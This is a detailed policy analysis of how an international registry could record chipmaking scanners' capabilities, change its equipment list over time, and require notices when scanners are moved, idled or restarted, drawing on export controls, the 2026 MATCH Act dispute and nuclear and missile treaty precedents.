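Dry scanners show why resolution alone is a poor guide to what a scanner can print. Ahmad and Wagner conclude that SMIC makes the fins of its newest transistors, which are 32 nm apart, from a printed pattern with a pitch of 128 nm. ASML's XT:1450, a dry scanner from 2006, could print that pattern, since its resolution of 57 nm corresponds to a pitch of 114 nm. But the Jamestown Foundation gives the scanner's overlay as 7 nm, which would use up nearly all of the 8 nm margin. Jamestown also finds that the DUV machines that China's industry ministry has promoted have similar resolution to a 2015 ASML model but far worse overlay.

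Much of the industry's progress has been in overlay. Nikon's first DUV tool eventually reached a resolution of 250 nm and an overlay of 100 nm, according to SemiAnalysis, while ASML's NXT:2100i of 2022 has an overlay of 1.5 nm. Between those machines, overlay improved more than 60-fold and single-exposure resolution less than sevenfold.

### Where export law draws the line

The 2023 US rule covers any scanner with a wavelength shorter than 193 nm, which includes EUV. It covers scanners with a wavelength of 193 nm or longer only if they meet conditions on both resolution and overlay.

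The condition on resolution is a "minimum resolvable feature size" of 45 nm or less. The exporter calculates this size with the formula above instead of measuring it on a wafer. The rule fixes the process factor in the formula at 0.25. The earlier version of the test, which governments shared through the Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls, used 0.35. The table shows the result with each factor.

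| Scanner | Wavelength | Numerical aperture | Result with 0.35 | Result with 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry 193 nm | 193 nm | 0.93 | 73 nm | 52 nm |
| Immersion | 193 nm | 1.35 | 50 nm | 36 nm |
| EUV, standard | 13.5 nm | 0.33 | 14 nm | 10 nm |
| EUV, high numerical aperture | 13.5 nm | 0.55 | 9 nm | 6 nm |

An immersion scanner's calculated feature size was 50 nm under the old factor, which failed to meet the condition, but is 36 nm under the new one, which meets it. The old factor also overstated the width of the lines the machine actually prints, which is 38 nm.

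With a factor of 0.35, a 193 nm scanner would need a numerical aperture of at least 1.50 to reach 45 nm. With water under the lens, the aperture can't exceed water's refractive index of about 1.44, so no scanner of this kind could have met the test. With a factor of 0.25, the scanner needs an aperture of about 1.07, which it can easily reach with water but not in air. The new test is therefore almost the same as checking for water under the lens. A treaty can specify that check directly and avoid an argument about the factor, which decides whether hundreds of machines count.

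The condition on overlay uses "dedicated chuck overlay", which is how accurately a scanner places a new pattern on one that the same scanner printed earlier. (The chuck is the table that holds the wafer.) The US rule has one band for values up to 1.50 nm and a second for values above that, up to 2.4 nm. Foreign-made goods are usually exempt from US licensing if they contain little enough American content, but the Bureau of Industry and Security ended that exemption for scanners in the second band, with one exception. This brought the NXT:1980Di under US control and set a stricter standard than the Dutch rule published that June, as the South China Morning Post reported.

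The Netherlands also uses performance thresholds, according to *Updated Dutch Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, CSIS's translation of the rules. The Dutch overlay limit was 1.50 nm in 2023 and rose to 2.40 nm in September 2024. The NXT:1980i's overlay falls between the two values, so the first rule did not cover it.

If the registry required only an "overlay" figure, owners' answers wouldn't be comparable. The 2.5 nm that Tom's Hardware gives for the NXT:1980i is its matched-machine overlay, for patterns that different scanners print on the same wafer. This is always harder to control than overlay on a single scanner, so the figure can make the NXT:1980i seem to fall outside both rules. Fabs need both figures, because a wafer rarely goes back to the same scanner for every layer. The treaty should also specify which statistic to report. For electron-beam writers, the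 US rule uses the average error plus three standard deviations, but its definition for scanners doesn't specify a statistic. If errors average zero with a standard deviation of 0.8 nm, an owner could report either 0.8 or 2.4 nm.

If the registry lists every immersion scanner whatever its overlay, the figure only has to describe the machine.

### What SMIC prints with immersion scanners

The best public evidence of what immersion scanners can do comes from laboratories that buy chips and cut them open. SMIC makes Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor on N+3, its third 7 nm-class process. Outsiders spent months guessing whether N+3 was a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved version of the previous one, until TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) settled the question with measurements.

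In a teardown published in June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner imaged thin slices of the chip with an electron microscope. The table's middle columns give their measurements, and the last column multiplies the pitch by two or four to give the pitch the scanner had to print.

| Part of the chip | Pitch | Likely method | Printed pitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiring layers 4 to 6 | 80–82 nm | Single exposure | 80–82 nm |
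| Wiring layer 2 | 40 nm | Double patterning | 80 nm |
| Wiring layer 1 | 38 nm | Double patterning | 76 nm |
| Lowest wiring layer | 32.5 nm | Quadruple patterning | 130 nm |
| Transistor fins | 32 nm | Quadruple patterning | 128 nm |

SMIC's finest printed pitch, 76 nm, is the smallest that a scanner with a resolution (half-pitch) of 38 nm can print, so SMIC has used its scanners' full resolution.

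The chip has 113 million transistors per square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's N6 process, which uses EUV on several layers, according to Tom's Hardware. SMIC achieved part of this density through design choices, such as placing electrical contacts directly above the active part of the transistor. TechInsights found N+3 much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. Ahmad and Wagner estimate that a further SMIC process could match TSMC's 5 nm density by using quadruple patterning on more layers, at higher cost and with less margin for error. There is therefore strong evidence that immersion scanners can make 7 nm-class chips, but a true 5 nm equivalent is still a projection.

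Ahmad and Wagner can tell double from quadruple patterning in their teardown images, but not which wavelength printed a layer. The belief that SMIC works without EUV rests on its lack of access to the machines. Treaty inspectors couldn't prove from a teardown alone that a chip came from a hidden EUV scanner.

Teardowns also can't measure yield, because a laboratory that buys a phone only sees a chip that worked. The 20% yield used earlier for SMIC's 5 nm process comes from the American Enterprise Institute paper, which also estimates that the process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's. According to 3DTested, an analyst at TechInsights expects N+3 to have serious yield problems because of its tight wiring. These are outsiders' estimates, and only the plant's own records could show whether they are right.

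### Four ways to record capability

The registry could record the maker's nominal node, the scanner's physical parameters as installed, the process the plant runs on it, or the finest process anyone has demonstrated on that model. The table compares these options for two NXT:1980i scanners. One owner has fitted better stages and sensors, and the other has moved an unmodified scanner from a 28 nm line to a 7 nm line.

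| What the registry records | Upgraded scanner | Scanner reassigned from 28 nm to 7 nm |
|---|---|---|
| Maker's nominal node | No change | No change |
| Physical parameters as installed | Better overlay, perhaps higher speed | No change |
| Process actually run | Changes only if the plant starts making finer chips | Changes from 28 nm to 7 nm |
| Finest process shown on the model | No change | No change; already 7 nm-class |

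Both cases are realistic. Chinese fabs have reportedly made such upgrades already. The Centre for Technology & Statecraft warns that fabs could also reassign scanners they bought for older chips, and Tom's Hardware accepts that this is possible at a cost.

A scanner's nominal node doesn't reflect either change, and it is misleading even before they occur. TrendForce, citing the Financial Times, describes the immersion scanner that Yuliangsheng built as a 28 nm tool, although SMIC is using it to make 7 nm-class chips. The label describes what the machine prints in a single exposure. If the registry used this label, a state could truthfully declare its scanners as 28 nm tools while using them to make AI processors.

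Physical parameters reveal the upgrade but not the reassignment, though they would already have shown that the scanner could do 7 nm work while it was on the 28 nm line. They also work for a new domestically built model with no production history. The American Enterprise Institute paper recommends much the same approach for export controls, with rules based on wavelength, aperture, overlay and immersion instead of the node a buyer declares. The US rule already uses physical parameters for scanners, though other parts of US policy still depend on who the buyer is and what it plans to make.

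In that rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced "capable of" with "designed for" for several deposition tools, to avoid covering equipment for older chips. That wording would not suit a registry, because a scanner that its owner has upgraded can do more than its designer intended. The registry should record what each scanner can do in its current state.

The process actually run is the only one of the four that reveals the reassignment, and inspectors need it to work out how many exposures each wafer takes. But it can change within weeks, and the operator is the main source of information about it. Company names for processes don't help much, as the guessing about N+3 showed, so the operator should declare the smallest pitches and the type of transistor. US law already counts any logic chip with non-planar transistors, such as those with fins, as advanced, whatever its maker calls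 it. To check a declaration, an inspector could take a wafer from a declared 28 nm line and have a laboratory cut it open. Chips of that generation normally have flat transistors, so fins would be a clear sign that the declaration was false.

If an operator refuses to declare its process, the treaty could treat the line as making advanced chips. US export law similarly requires a company to get a licence if it knows its chipmaking tools are going to a Chinese fab but doesn't know whether the fab makes advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security expects this rule to burden Chinese companies less if they are open about what they make.

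The finest process shown on a scanner model is useful as a warning, but it is a poor field for an individual scanner's entry. Once one plant has made 7 nm chips on an NXT:1980i, every scanner of that family would carry the same label, including those in plants that make only car electronics. The label might also be wrong, because a teardown doesn't show which model printed the chip. A single measurement can mislead too. SMIC's lowest wiring layer has a tighter pitch than the 36 nm in Intel's latest processors, yet Intel's process is far ahead overall.

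It is best to record physical parameters in each scanner's entry and the process in a separate record for the production line, and to date both. The scanner's entry would give its wavelength, numerical aperture, whether it uses water immersion, both overlay figures and its maximum speed. The treaty body could keep its own notes on the finest process demonstrated on each scanner model. The nominal node can be left out.

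### Trade secrets

Chipmakers and toolmakers will object that these parameters are trade secrets. The objection is weak for wavelength, aperture and advertised overlay, because toolmakers publish them. It is much stronger for the overlay and speed that a scanner reaches in a particular plant. Engineers spend years tuning their machines, and a competitor who saw the results could estimate the plant's costs and yield.

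Owners could declare bands instead of exact values. For dedicated chuck overlay, the bands might be 1.50 nm or less, over 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm, over 2.40 and up to 5 nm, and over 5 nm. The 1.50 and 2.40 nm boundaries come from existing law, so exporters already know where most models fall. In the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's count of China's fleet, the 28 most advanced scanners would go in the first band and the NXT:1980i family in the second. The older scanners would probably be split between the second band and the looser ones.

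An owner could improve a scanner's overlay from 2.3 to 1.6 nm, a large improvement, without changing its band. The treaty should require owners to report any upgrade to the stages, optics or sensors, even when the band stays the same. Measurements near a boundary will vary, perhaps from 2.38 nm one month to 2.43 nm the next. The scanner should stay in the tightest band it has ever reached, because an owner could easily put it slightly out of adjustment before a test.

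Inspectors would use the top of the speed band to calculate a plant's maximum output. The American Enterprise Institute paper gives a range of 275 to 330 wafers an hour for the scanners China mostly buys. Using 330 for a machine that runs at 275 would make the calculated maximum 20% too high, which is a small error compared with the uncertainty about yield.

Pitches are harder to keep secret, because anyone can buy a phone and measure its processor. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* offers customers the pitch of every wiring layer in SMIC's process and a reconstruction of the full set of masks. A chipmaker loses little by declaring this information to inspectors, since its competitors can already buy it. But processors that a state makes only for its own data centres may never reach a laboratory, so inspectors would have to take samples at the plant.

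## Changing the list as technology changes

A treaty signed in 2022 that listed every immersion scanner then on sale by model name would have missed the machine that Yuliangsheng built and SMIC began testing in 2025. The treaty body's engineers could add such machines as they appear, but if the engineers can add machines without limits, states may end up with duties they never accepted. For example, if the engineers added older scanners, a state that had two plants to declare when it joined might have to open dozens to inspectors.

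Drafters have to decide who may change the list, by what vote and how fast, and whether a state that disagrees can opt out of a change.

### How other agreements change their lists

| List | Who decides | Vote | Time the rules allow | Can a state stay out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wassenaar Arrangement, sensitive goods | The 42 member states | Consensus | One revision a year | It can block the change |
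| European Union, sensitive goods | European Commission | None, unless Parliament or Council objects | Two to four months for objections | No |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, schedules | All parties, after the Executive Council's advice | Silence counts as consent; after an objection, two-thirds if consensus fails | 90 days to object, then 180 to take effect | No |
| Montreal Protocol, tighter limits | Meeting of the parties | Two-thirds if consensus fails, with majorities of both developing and developed states | Six months' notice, then six to take effect | No |
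| Montreal Protocol, new substances | Meeting of the parties, then each state | Two-thirds if consensus fails, then ratification | Often years | Yes, by not ratifying |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, weapon types | Joint Consultative Group of the parties | Consensus | No fixed time | It can block the change |

Requiring consensus to change the list protects every state from unwanted duties, but it also lets any one state block a change. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which works by consensus, coordinates its members' export controls, including those on lithography. Russia is a member, and since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 it has blocked most additions other members proposed.

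Some Wassenaar members then adopted controls without the group's agreement. The Netherlands put its 2023 controls on immersion scanners in a national regulation. In September 2025 the European Commission added items to the EU list that Wassenaar had never adopted, including quantum computers and some lithography, etching and deposition equipment. The Commission reasoned that EU states had already committed themselves to these controls and that only other countries' objections had kept Wassenaar from adopting them.

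Acting in a smaller group works for export controls because each government decides what leaves its own territory, but it would do much less for a registry. If the Netherlands and Japan declared a new kind of tool and China did not, the other parties would learn nothing about tools of that kind in Chinese fabs.

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer model. It bans using any toxic chemical as a weapon, so its lists of named chemicals, called schedules, mainly determine what states must declare and what inspectors may visit. The schedules did not change for 22 years after the convention took effect in 1997. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, used a Novichok nerve agent that the schedules did not cover. In November 2019 the parties adopted by consensus two proposals to amend the schedules, one from the United States, Canada and the Netherlands and one from Russia. Both took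 effect in June 2020.

The convention's time limits suggest that a change could take less than a year, but this one took 27 months from the attack. Chinese toolmakers reportedly plan to build 25 immersion scanners in less time. Each side got its own chemicals onto the list, which probably helped. The United States and China might likewise find it easier to add tools in pairs, such as one that matters mostly in American fabs and one that matters mostly in Chinese ones.

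Under the Montreal Protocol, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, the parties can vote to speed up cuts in a substance the protocol already controls, and the decision binds all of them. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The parties agreed in 2016 to add hydrofluorocarbons, which are used in refrigerators and air conditioners, but the United States did not ratify the amendment until 2022.

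National courts might not treat a vote to change the list as binding unless the treaty explicitly provides for it. In 2006 a US federal appeals court declined to treat as binding American law a later decision by the parties to the Montreal Protocol on exemptions for the pesticide methyl bromide. The judges saw constitutional problems in letting an international body make law for the United States. The protocol's tighter limits have a firmer basis because the text the Senate approved provides for them. A scanner treaty should likewise spell out which changes a vote can make.

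The 1990 treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which Russia left in 2023, combined a physical definition with a list of named models. A battle tank was an armoured fighting vehicle that weighed at least 16.5 tonnes and carried a gun of at least 75 mm calibre. A protocol listed the existing models that met this definition, and the parties could update it without amending the treaty. A state gained little by blocking a new entry, since a tank that met the definition counted anyway. The protocol also listed "look-alikes", vehicles that resembled troop carriers but did not count as troop carriers. A similar list would help inspectors tell dry scanners from immersion models.

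### The dispute over the MATCH Act

The United States and the Netherlands are allies with similar export rules, yet in 2026 they quarreled over who decides which scanners to control. The cause was the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill to restrict sales of chipmaking tools to China. The version introduced in April covered every immersion scanner "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics", but exempted existing foreign-owned plants in China.

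Allied countries that supply such tools would have had 150 days to adopt equivalent controls, and US officials could have extended this once by up to 90 days. After that, the officials would have had to apply American controls to the allies' exports of any tool that contained controlled American parts or technology, however small the amount.

The bill's text changed quickly. Later that month, its House sponsor offered a substitute, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026), which gave allies 240 days, with a possible 60 more. It replaced the reference to immersion scanners with references to entries in the US export regulations as they stood on 1 January 2026. Lawmakers also dropped a blanket ban on cryogenic etching tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*. According to American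 Compass, an advocacy group, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 36 to 8, and a stronger version went into the Senate's defence bill.

By December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the MATCH Act to the final defence package, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress had not yet passed the package, but it has passed one every year for half a century.

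The sponsors of the MATCH Act present it as a matter of fairness as well as security. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* says it would close loopholes and level the playing field for American firms. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, argues that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and eventually push ASML out of the market.

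The Dutch government formally rejected the US MATCH Act in November, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, wants the Netherlands to decide for itself what Dutch companies may export to China (Omroep Brabant, *Wat is de Match Act en waarom maakt ASML zich zorgen*). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, sided with the Dutch, saying that allies should coordinate their controls and not impose them on each other (tv3.lt, *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*).

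ASML has told investors to expect about 20% of its 2026 revenue from China, Eastland notes. Beijing has condemned the bill as "technological terrorism", tv3.lt reports. China also adopted decrees in 2026 threatening heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by obeying American law.

The two allied governments disagree mainly about whether to refuse the licences and who makes the final decision, and less about which machines matter. Dutch licensing has covered the NXT:1980i since September 2024, and the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's count includes only about 45 older immersion scanners in China.

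A sales ban on immersion scanners affects the production of ordinary chips as well as AI processors, because the same scanners print the 28 nm chips in cars and appliances. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28 nm chips, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*.

States should find it easier to agree on a list for a registry than on one that restricts trade, because an owner who declares a scanner can still buy parts for it and print any chips the treaty allows. But they would resist an addition if they expected it to lead to a trade restriction. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, every transfer of AI chipmaking equipment needs the Executive Council's consent. If one list governed both declarations and transfers, each addition would also restrict trade. Separate lists would avoid this, and the one for declarations could be longer.

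### What a servicing ban would do to makers' records

A servicing ban would cut off the service records that inspectors could compare with China's declaration. The April bill counted installation, calibration, repair, software updates and remote diagnosis as servicing, and would have refused permission for all of it at the Chinese plants it covered.

The damage would build up slowly. Suppose 5% of the 343 immersion scanners in the Centre for Technology & Statecraft's estimate moved, changed hands or shut down each year, the same rough assumption as in the earlier cost estimate. ASML's records would still be right for about 294 of them after three years and 265 after five. After five years, about 78 records would be wrong, and ASML couldn't tell which.

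Some of the knowledge might pass to a Chinese company instead. Hindustan Times reports that @lithos_graphein, the anonymous lithography veteran, thinks Shanghai Aishengna would probably take over the machines if ASML had to stop. The veteran says the company could hire ASML's local staff, dismantle scanners and mine their data. The treaty body would then have to get its service records from a state-owned company in the country it was checking.

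The milder version in the defence package would require toolmakers to get US permission to service restricted tools, Eastland reports, but would not ban servicing outright. This might help a future registry, since each application would presumably name the machine, the plant and the work. That depends on Washington granting most of the licences, because a company that expects a refusal will stop applying.

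### Model names, thresholds and demonstrated use

Model names go out of date fastest. A toolmaker can launch a new model or rename an old one in a month, so the treaty body's engineers should be able to update the names themselves. This is safe if the names only illustrate a physical definition, as they did for tanks. An owner who disputes an addition could appeal, but should declare the machine in the meantime.

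A physical definition lasts longer than a numerical limit, especially if it is based on how the machine works. "Water between lens and wafer" will describe an immersion scanner as well in 2040 as it does now. The Dutch overlay limit and the process factor in the US rule each decide whether hundreds of machines count, and governments have changed both since 2023. Engineers shouldn't make such changes alone. The parties could vote to change a number within limits set by the treaty, as parties to the Montreal Protocol do, and use a ratified amendment to add a new class of machine.

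In October 2026, three US industry groups, including the chip-equipment association SEMI, warned senators against writing technical definitions into law because they go out of date, according to Amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, an opinion piece against the bill. The warning applies well to the House substitute, which referred to the export regulations as they stood on a single date, but less to the original wording, which named the whole class of immersion tools.

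Of the reasons for changing the list, demonstrated use is the hardest to establish, because the evidence can be disputed. If a laboratory cut open an AI chip and concluded that its maker had used only dry scanners, that would be a reason to list them. But cutting open a chip can't show which wavelength of light was used to print a layer. The treaty body could investigate and recommend a listing, and the parties would then vote.

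How easily the list can be changed depends heavily on the voting rule. If each of 42 states had an independent 2% chance of objecting to a proposal, consensus would succeed only 43% of the time. If only two states had a veto, the figure would be 96%. Real objections are not random, though, and the United States and China, the two states that would insist on a veto, would also be the most likely to object. Requiring a two-thirds majority that includes both would stop smaller states from blocking changes, but it wouldn't resolve a deadlock between the two.

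### Provisional listing, removal and review

Provisional listing would limit the harm from such a deadlock. When a new kind of tool appears that the definition doesn't cover, such as a production-scale nanoimprint or X-ray machine, the treaty body could require states to declare it for two years. They would report only the number of machines and each one's maker and location. The listing would then lapse unless the parties voted to confirm it. A state could stall until the two years ran out, but the others would at least know how many machines existed at the start.

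The duty to register should cover machines that owners already have on the day a listing is proposed. The House bill acknowledged that extending the allies' deadline might let China stockpile equipment. If a registry covered only machines bought after the proposal, owners would have the same reason to buy early.

A registry needs a different test for removing obsolete tools than export controls do. Besides the tools it named, the MATCH Act covered equipment that no country of concern makes in high volume at a quality comparable to the market leader's. Once China could make a class of tool at that volume and quality, there would be less point in denying it the foreign version. But a registry would then have more reason to keep the class on its list, because foreign sales records don't include scanners that China builds itself.

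A class of machines should leave the registry only when an undeclared machine of that class could no longer add a meaningful number of AI chips. A machine's age is a poor guide, because SMIC's newest chips include a layer that a 2006 dry scanner has the resolution to print. Removal is also hard to reverse, because after a few years without reports, machines will have moved and the treaty body would need a new baseline declaration. States could first switch from listing each machine to reporting a yearly count for each site, and stop reporting only after the next full review.

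The House bill required US officials to review their equipment list every year. A version its sponsor offered in June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), added a requirement to consult allies during the review. A yearly review would suit the registry's model names and provisional listings. Changes to the classes could wait for a conference every five years, the usual interval in arms control, with an earlier meeting if a third of the parties asked for one.

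## Reporting transfers, moves, idling and restarts

A baseline declaration starts to go out of date the first time an owner sells, moves or switches off a scanner. To keep it current, the treaty must define which status a machine can have and how soon the treaty body has to hear of each change. No AI treaty draft does this for scanners. The rules below adapt those of missile treaties and nuclear safeguards to a machine that takes weeks or months to dismantle, ship and requalify. (Requalifying means printing test wafers until the scanner meets its specifications in its new place.)

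### Nine statuses

| Status | Condition of the machine |
|---|---|
| Ordered | A toolmaker has accepted the order, but no covered tool exists yet |
| In assembly | Frame and optics are together at a factory or refurbishment centre |
| In transit | The modules are in crates between two declared sites |
| Installed | The scanner is at its bay, but engineers have not released it for production |
| Operating | It prints production wafers |
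| Idle | It is still connected at its bay but prints few production wafers or none |
| In storage | It is at a declared site, disconnected, whole or in crates |
| Awaiting elimination | The owner has asked to scrap it, and inspectors have not yet confirmed this |
| Eliminated | Inspectors have confirmed the elimination, and the scanner no longer counts |

Scanners with the status "ordered" are recorded only as a number, because there are no machines to identify yet, and they should not count toward a country's total. A scanner gets its own entry when assembly begins, and it counts toward the total until inspectors confirm its elimination. A used scanner being refurbished returns to the "in assembly" status under its old entry.

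The treaty body can also use the statuses to detect missing or incorrect reports. Nobody can run a scanner still in crates, so if an entry goes from "in transit" straight to "operating", someone has failed to send a notice. If the number of an eliminated scanner appears in a new notice, either a clerk has made a mistake or the scanner was never eliminated.

### How missile treaties and nuclear safeguards handle changes

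Under New START, the United States and Russia exchanged complete data every six months and sent notices in between. They had to report most changes in the data within five days, but they gave 48 hours' warning before a new solid-fuel missile left its factory and announced a conversion or elimination before the work began. A report after the event is good enough if the other side only needs to correct its list, but the other side needs notice beforehand if it may want to watch.

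The U.S. Department of Defense publishes a change-of-data form that asks for each item's unique identifier, the place and date of the change, and the total number of items afterwards. The total is a useful check. If a fab had 14 scanners, reports one arrival and gives a new total of 16, it has left out a notice.

Nuclear safeguards allow more time. The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the model for the standard agreement, requires an inventory change report within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change happened, so a change made on the first of a month can go unreported for about 60 days. That would be too slow for a scanner that has started running. By the earlier estimate, one immersion scanner could print the critical layers of at most 80,000 to 160,000 working AI chips in that time.

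Companies can report much faster than this. US rules on safeguarded nuclear material (*Inventory change reports*, Code of Federal Regulations) give the shipper until the end of the next working day to report, and the receiver 10 days.

For larger exports of nuclear material, the country must also notify the IAEA in advance, normally at least two weeks before the material is prepared for shipping. Inspectors can then check and seal it before it leaves. The importing country's notice must arrive at least seven days before unpacking, according to the IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangement to the Agreement* (2017), the template for the detailed rules under each agreement. Inspectors may watch the unpacking, but they can't delay the export or the unpacking. If a shipment is significantly delayed, the country must send a special report immediately.

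The IAEA then matches the shipper's report with the receiver's. Material that moves within a country stays on the account of the site that shipped it until the other site reports its arrival. Exports go on a separate account until the receiving country confirms that it has taken responsibility for them. Twice a year, the IAEA sends each country a list of unmatched shipments and receipts. The IAEA may take up to three months to prepare the list, so a shipment from early January might not appear on a list until the end of September.

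Matching reports should be easier for scanners than for uranium. Two plants that weigh the same batch of uranium will get slightly different results, and analysts have to decide whether the difference is measurement error. A scanner's serial number either matches or doesn't, so the treaty body's computers could compare reports every night and send out queries about any mismatches the next morning.

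In addition to sending individual notices, every country should confirm its full list of scanners every six months, even if nothing has changed. Otherwise, when an owner reports nothing, nobody can tell whether its entry is accurate or forgotten. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Regulatory Improvements to the Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System* (2008) describes how some companies had not updated their inventories in the national database for years or even decades, because they held or moved amounts too small for the reporting rules to apply. A scanner registry would have no minimum quantity, but a fab whose machines never move could also go years without sending a notice.

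### Deadlines for a machine that moves slowly

The table gives one possible set of deadlines. In each case the company tells its national authority, which reports to the treaty body. Any change not listed in the table would need the treaty body's agreement.

| Change of status | Who reports | When |
|---|---|---|
| New or cancelled orders | Toolmaker's country | As a total in the six-monthly list |
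| Ordered to in assembly | Toolmaker's country | Within 5 days after |
| Any working or stored scanner to in transit | Sender's country | 14 days before dismantling or packing, and within 5 days after departure |
| In transit to in assembly or installed | Receiver's country | 7 days before unpacking, and within 5 days after it |
| In transit to in storage, with crates unopened | Receiver's country | Within 5 days after arrival |
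| In assembly to installed, at the same site | Operator's country | Within 5 days after |
| Installed to operating | Operator's country | Within 5 days after the first production wafer |
| Operating to idle | Operator's country | Within 5 days after the end of the quarter |
| Idle to operating | Operator's country | Within 5 days after production resumes |
| Installed, operating or idle to in storage | Operator's country | 14 days before disconnection |
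| In storage to installed | Operator's country | 14 days before anyone breaks the seals |
| Idle or in storage to awaiting elimination | Owner's country | Within 5 days after the owner decides |
| Awaiting elimination to in storage | Owner's country | 14 days before |
| Awaiting elimination to eliminated | Treaty body | When inspectors confirm it |

A new owner, operator or bay needs a notice within five days too, even if the status stays the same.

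Moving a scanner takes so long that 14 days' notice should rarely delay anyone. Scher and colleagues would require the same notice before AI chips move. For scanners, the notice period should end when engineers start taking the machine apart, just as the notice period for nuclear material ends when packing starts. If it ended when the truck left, inspectors would arrive to find the machine already packed in closed crates.

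A scanner that is idle but still connected might restart within a day or so, and a fab can't always predict when a customer will place an urgent order. Reporting the restart afterwards is more practical than giving advance notice, and the delay matters little if idle scanners count in full anyway. A stored scanner needs advance notice because inspectors will have sealed it and need to be there when the owner opens it.

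Under these rules, a new scanner requires seven notices or list entries between its order and its first production wafer, and a used one that changes fabs requires five. With about 180 new EUV and immersion scanners a year, and 5% of an assumed fleet of 1,950 moving or changing hands, the treaty body would receive around 1,700 notices and entries a year, or seven each working day. A small office could handle that number, since most would match automatically.

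### When a scanner counts as idle

A nuclear plant remains under IAEA safeguards after it stops operating. The Additional Protocol, a supplement to the standard safeguards agreement that gives inspectors wider access, separates closed-down facilities from decommissioned ones. A facility is closed down when the operator has stopped work and removed the nuclear material, and decommissioned only when the operator has also removed the equipment essential for its use or made it inoperable. *Considerations for Safeguards Implementation in the Post-Operational Facility Life Cycle* explains that a country's safeguards duties continue until the IAEA itself has determined that the facility is decommissioned. According to the IAEA, more than 200 nuclear facilities had permanently stopped operating by March 2023.

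*Knowledge Transfer and Training in Safeguards for Decommissioned Nuclear Facilities* notes that inspecting a nuclear facility takes less effort as the operator removes material and essential equipment. But an idle scanner is itself the essential equipment, and wafers and resist are much easier to get than uranium. It therefore resembles a closed-down plant that still has all its machinery, and only an eliminated scanner resembles a decommissioned one.

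Engineers may use words like "decommissioned" more loosely than a treaty does. Draft regulations from the UK Government (2026) replace "decommissioned" with "decommissioned for safeguards purposes", and add that operations must have stopped permanently and the nuclear material must be gone. A fab manager might likewise call a scanner decommissioned when it is only unplugged, so the registry should accept only the statuses on its own list.

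Idling is hard to define because several situations look alike to an inspector. A scanner that isn't running may be down for maintenance, short of work or waiting for a part, or its owner may be holding it in reserve. Other records and nearby machines can help to distinguish these cases. Maintenance leaves a work order and usually ends within days or weeks, and a missing part leaves a purchase order. If demand is low, the machines around the scanner should be slow as well. If one scanner sits unused for a year while the others in the hall run day and night, and nobody has ordered a part for it, a deliberate reserve is the most likely explanation.

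The registry could define a scanner as idle after a set number of days without exposures. This would cover scanners that are still connected, and the data would come from the machine's own logs, but owners could easily evade it. If the limit were 30 days, an owner could avoid idle status by running a batch of 25 wafers every four weeks, which takes less than six minutes at 275 wafers an hour. A threshold based on output over a whole quarter would be harder to evade. At 275 wafers an hour and 7,000 hours a year, a scanner can make about 480,000 exposures a quarter, so a 5% threshold would be 24,000 exposures.

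The logs belong to the owner, who might alter them. Each exposure uses many pulses of light, so inspectors could compare the logs with the light source's pulse counter, if it has one the owner can't reset. Even accurate logs partly reflect how the owner schedules work. Suppose a fab with ten scanners has enough work for six. It could run all ten at 60% of capacity and declare none idle, or run six at full capacity and declare four idle. Its output and spare capacity would be the same either way.

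The alternative is to check whether the scanner is physically disconnected. An inspector can see that it is cut off from power, cooling water and its light source, and can seal the connections. This is much stronger evidence than a log, and the owner can't restart the machine without breaking a seal. But a rule based on disconnection would miss every unused scanner that is still plugged in, and those are the quickest to restart.

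The registry can use both rules. A scanner with low output is listed as idle, and one that has been disconnected and sealed is listed as in storage. Maintenance doesn't need its own status. If it brings a scanner's output for the quarter below the threshold, the scanner is listed as idle, and its entry gives the reason and any missing part.

If a US servicing ban stopped ASML from supplying spare parts to China, dozens of immersion scanners there might truthfully be reported as idle. If a Chinese company later learned to make the part they all lacked, many of them could restart within a few months.

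A country could also build a reserve without lying. Suppose the treaty limited it to 100 operating immersion scanners but set no limit on idle ones. Each year it could buy ten new scanners and declare ten old ones idle. After five years it would have 100 operating scanners and 50 idle ones. If it had also kept enough of the other machines a production line needs, it could increase its scanner capacity by half soon after leaving the treaty.

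New START closed a similar gap by applying its limit of 800 to both deployed and non-deployed launchers, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2016) explains. A limit on scanners should likewise include those that are idle, in storage or awaiting elimination.

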